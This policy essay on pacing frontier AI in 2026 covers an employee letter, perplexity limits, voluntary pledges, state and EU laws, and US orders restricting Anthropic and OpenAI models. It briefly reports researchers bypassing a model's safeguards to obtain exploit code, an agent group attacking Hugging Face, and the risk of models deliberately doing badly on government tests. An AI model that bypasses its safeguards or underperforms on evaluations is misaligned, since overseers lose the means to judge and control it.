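On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and oversight needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Willison quotes it. The letter had about 1,200 signers at first and later 1,386, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

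The signers of the letter said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. They asked for the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This request made the letter easier to sign and committed nobody to delaying a model.

A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) went further, urging the companies to negotiate a pacing framework themselves immediately and to let third parties verify it.

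Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made that month's most detailed case for pacing, by which he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe, not stopping training. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He thought they could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His main worries were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

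He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

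Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This is a useful first step because a company can tell whether a rival has slowed down only if somebody can inspect the rival's work. But Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have not received the same access as employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

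The other steps are harder. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that antitrust law might forbid rivals to agree on a pause. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would not reduce the danger from internal models. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese newspaper called the plan an attempt to exclude China from governing AI.

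Critics also doubted the motives behind calls for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit on progress could protect whichever company is ahead. This is a good reason to have someone other than the leader set the limit, but not a reason to have no limit. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that biologists restrained themselves at the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, whereas Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. AI companies are also under commercial pressure, so their position is more like Boeing's.

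Amodei expects some restraint to spread without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies usually became more interested in those practices. In the two-company example, this would raise the 80 that a company gets for holding back alone. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to influence others much, and that staying there encourages them to race.

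### Perplexity as a shared limit

Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to measure how far each had advanced. Pachocki suggested perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

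OpenAI published its scores on its own internal code. If the logarithms are natural, a log-perplexity of L means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is e^(−L).

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
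| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Major new abilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki thinks AI could produce a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up. He proposes that companies agree not to pass a certain level of performance, measured by perplexity and other tests, until they reach a specific safety milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The limit would apply to development, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model internal.

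Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. But it also has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki acknowledges:

- Companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it used OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data.
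- Perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in the nearly three years between them.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, small improvements in perplexity may bring larger jumps in ability.
- The link between a score and a particular ability is visible only afterwards. Many other things were also improving when the mathematical results appeared.

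*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds that perplexity does not always favor the more accurate model. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right, giving the correct answer a probability of 60% on those and 40% on the one it misses. The second gets eight right, giving the correct answer 90% on those and 30% on the two it misses. The second model is less accurate but has the better (lower) log-perplexity, 0.33 against 0.55, because it is more confident when it is right.

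The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is the biggest problem for a binding limit. A company could stay just above the agreed perplexity and still make its model far more capable through later training. The measure would work better as an early warning within one company's series of models, combined with direct tests of dangerous abilities. Pachocki's mention of "other measurements" allows for this, but according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he has not proposed a first limit or a date for agreeing on one.

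Publishing the scores was a small sacrifice because, as Pachocki acknowledged, they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such information makes a race more dangerous, but rivals also need it to negotiate a limit. Microsoft quickly published its own score. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too, but thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from doing so until December 14, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

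## Turning a voluntary norm into a binding one

Companies that agreed on a perplexity limit would still need a reason to keep to it when breaking it would benefit them. In the two-company example, that reason was a high enough expected cost of releasing. Pledges, laws and government orders can all raise that cost, but by very different amounts.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed on in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders probe their models for dangerous behavior, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting what their models could and couldn't do. The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept them.

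In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

The companies did best where keeping the promise cost them little. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would want customers to know about anyway. The average score for protecting model weights, which costs money and wins few customers, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

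Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so a company that scored zero for protecting its weights may have had security measures but withheld details that could help a thief. High scores may not be an effect of the pledge either. The first seven signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business practices were already closer to what they promised.

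### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and four others joined later. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds. The White House commitments had not included a promise to hold back a model.

The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen had not kept every part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with published policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight without one. The pledge gave the British and South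 Korean governments, which had received it, no way to penalize companies that broke it.

Publishing a framework did not commit a company to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These standards are strict for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better using existing practices.

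The frameworks were weakest at defining how much risk a company would tolerate, which matters most for a release. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to stop at a threshold. Most also used phrases like "may consider" to keep their discretion over major steps such as pausing development.

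Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The Seoul text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies to change their approach but says they will publish their reasons. Weakening a commitment without explanation therefore seems to break the pledge, and it is one of the few breaches an outsider can find by comparing two versions of a document.

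The scores cover companies' written policies, but a company's conduct can be better or worse than its policy. For example, Anthropic went beyond its own policy when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

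1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by specifying who should check. But Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it establishes no common auditor or testing method, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one. None of the four layers includes a provision for delaying a model whose problems the company can't fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

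Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but they can't see inside one another's laboratories. Even the outside evaluators Anthropic invited have not received the access employees have.

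The accord could still gain some force indirectly. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so if the company told investors that an auditor had approved its controls when none had, it could be sued for misleading them. The signers also wrote that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53 turns publishing a framework from a voluntary practice into a legal duty for large developers. The framework must cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

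New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must then publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can be up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

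These three laws work mainly through disclosure. A developer doesn't need a state's approval before it launches a model, and the fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The incident reports may matter more than the fines, because regulators, customers and courts can learn facts from them that a company would otherwise keep to itself.

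If a law fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A framework that mostly lists what the company "may consider" doing is almost impossible to violate. A legislature can prevent this by specifying what every framework must contain. Illinois's audits could also help if auditors judge whether the controls are adequate as well as whether the company followed them.

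### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Their developers have to assess and reduce those risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, so a vague framework can itself be a problem. A separate duty to publish a summary of training content applies to general-purpose models more widely.

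The Act is also the only one of these laws that clearly gives a regulator power over a model's availability. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, which is enough to affect the decision about a single launch.

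This power lets the Commission act against a model but doesn't require developers to get its permission first. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use it.

### The orders of June 2026

The US government had stronger tools available than any of these laws, and it used them on two companies within a month.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' skill at cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could help choose those partners. According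 to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, an earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after industry objected. The order also stated that it did not authorize any mandatory license for releasing a model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company, effective immediately, to suspend access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

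The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that recalling models for such narrow weaknesses would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

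Anthropic then tested whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. By this account, the bypass added almost no risk.

Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models pose. He said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

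Officials could reasonably have wanted to pause a hosted model while they investigated how far the bypass went, since Anthropic could switch it back on. That argument supports a suspension of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks. It also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders were using and which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 customers.

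OpenAI complied but publicly objected to a long-term arrangement, an objection Sam Altman had already raised with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) added that such a process kept the best tools from the public, businesses and cyber defenders. It also said that the model did not cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework. TechCentral quotes a narrower complaint from Altman, who called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but disliked the government "picking the customers".

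### How the companies regained access

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

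Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most advanced models, telling officials quickly about serious bypasses, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working toward a common industry standard. It began drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. With such a scale, officials could have stated in June how serious a bypass had to be before they would act.

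OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had approved the release.

### License or voluntary framework?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but officials' own words support its reading. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

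In both cases a company did something costly that it had publicly opposed, which is stronger evidence of a binding norm than any pledge has produced. But the companies were obeying particular decisions, from which other developers could not learn the rule. The genome laboratories, by contrast, knew in advance what they had to release and that their grants depended on it. The administration finished its framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics warned officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

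Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the military's use of Claude. That doesn't show the June order was retaliation, but nobody outside the government can rule that out without seeing the evidence. The Center for American Progress adds that officials could secretly give one political party's organization early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

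The government has good reason to keep the test questions classified, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the review procedure, so the government could publish who decides, how long a review may last, what kind of evidence justifies an order and how a company can appeal.

The critics mostly accept that a government should have some power to stop a release. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give oversight to a civilian agency. One of its sponsors contrasted this with burying oversight in the national security apparatus.

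### Releases that Europe got late

A law written for another purpose can also hold back a release. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets and judged regulation to be the main cause of 56 of them, or 82%. The usual obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video faced more trouble than those that handled only text. Nine other cases had causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

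These judgments are tentative because GovAI relied on public sources and because a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product isn't ready. Still, the difference between the EU and UK markets supports GovAI's reading. The two have similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to clarify how the rules applied to language models. A company could therefore face more risk in the EU for the same product.

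Meta had the highest rates, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had built up their legal departments and that the rules had become clearer. If so, some of the earlier delays came from uncertainty, which a regulator can reduce without weakening the protection.

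The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any launches, but its data end before enforcement began. It also shows that when only one market had a rule, companies usually launched elsewhere on schedule. Delaying European launches therefore gave Europeans' personal data some protection, but it would not have kept a dangerous capability from an attacker in another country.

### Combining liability with a head start

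Governments can also require someone to pay for harm that follows a release. In the two-company example, the developer paid. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) instead considers making the defender liable and asks how that liability should fit with a defender-first window.

In the model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. A defender-first window gives the bank time to search before the attacker can start. How hard the bank searches in that time depends on liability, because a bank that won't have to pay for a breach has less reason to look for flaws.

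Gans finds that making the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than making it liable for all of it, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon will hurry to find one first. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a breach would do $100 million of harm, and a partly liable bank has a 10% chance of suffering one. Full liability would lead it to spend another $4 million on defense. If the attacker's pace did not change, this would cut the chance to 5% and prevent $5 million of expected harm. But if the attacker speeds up and the chance falls only to 7%, society pays $4 million to prevent $3 million of expected harm. The bank may still find the spending worthwhile, because without it, the chance of a breach by the faster attacker might be 12%.

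A longer window reduces this problem because the attacker can't hurry while locked out. Gans therefore finds that the best level of liability stays the same or rises as the window gets longer, and that full liability is best once the window is long enough. But waiting also deprives everyone else of the model. If early access is very valuable to the public, a shorter window with partial liability can be better. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once, depending on the size of these effects.

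Gans also considers what happens when AI helps both sides find flaws faster. Staged access then becomes the best choice in more situations, but the window doesn't necessarily have to be longer.

These results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small, so they may not hold for software with thousands of unrepaired flaws. They are more useful for companies that can afford repairs than for the volunteers who struggled with Anthropic's reports under Project Glasswing. An unpaid maintainer who was made liable would probably abandon the project. A government could instead put the duty on companies that sell products containing the volunteer's code, since they have the money to help fix it.

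### When rivals may agree to wait

Companies would need less help from governments if they could agree among themselves to delay risky models, but antitrust law, which protects competition, makes such agreements difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner suggested that even the joint pledges of 2023 might raise antitrust questions.

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to keep products off the market looks like an agreement to restrict supply, which courts treat harshly. A safety motive isn't enough to make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger,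 and AI companies would have to make a similar argument about a race to release.

This suspicion is reasonable because companies can also agree to delay safety improvements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

The risk depends on what the companies agree and on who makes the decision. The table gives the likely position in US law.

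| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone to delay | Low | There is no agreement |
| They jointly ask Congress for a law that delays everyone | Low | The law protects efforts to persuade the government |
| They agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, and each makes its own release decisions | Moderate | Courts weigh the benefits of a shared standard against any harm to competition |
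| They agree that nobody will release before a date or milestone | High | The agreement directly limits what customers can buy |
| They obey a law or a valid government order | Low | The government made the decision |

The accord's promise to meet regularly and develop safety standards belongs in the third row. It would move to the fourth row if the companies used those meetings to coordinate launch dates. Trump's signature probably wouldn't protect them, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' informal approval of an agreement doesn't make it lawful.

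Congress could exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, although it is unclear whether the Act could cover a delay in releasing AI models. Any exemption should require the companies to publish the agreement and should expire unless the government renews it. Otherwise, leading developers could use it to protect their position from newcomers.

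### Weights published abroad

The order against Fable 5 worked within hours because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. The US government could not have recalled an open-weight model from China in the same way. While Fable 5 was offline, people could still use Kimi K2.7 for the work that had prompted the order.

National laws reach some foreign developers. Several Chinese companies, for example, have published the training summaries that the AI Act requires. A government can also stop companies in its territory from hosting a foreign model or building it into products. These measures work on organizations that want customers or have to obey the law, but not on a developer with no interest in the market or a criminal who has downloaded the model.

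How much time a national rule can gain therefore depends on how far behind the foreign models are. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyberattacks. A 30-day review fits easily within that gap and leaves time for repairs. If a government held back its own companies' models for a year, attackers could be using a comparable foreign model for the last five months or more, while defenders who relied on American services still waited. For a longer delay, the governments whose companies publish the weights would have to agree to it and be able to check each other's compliance.
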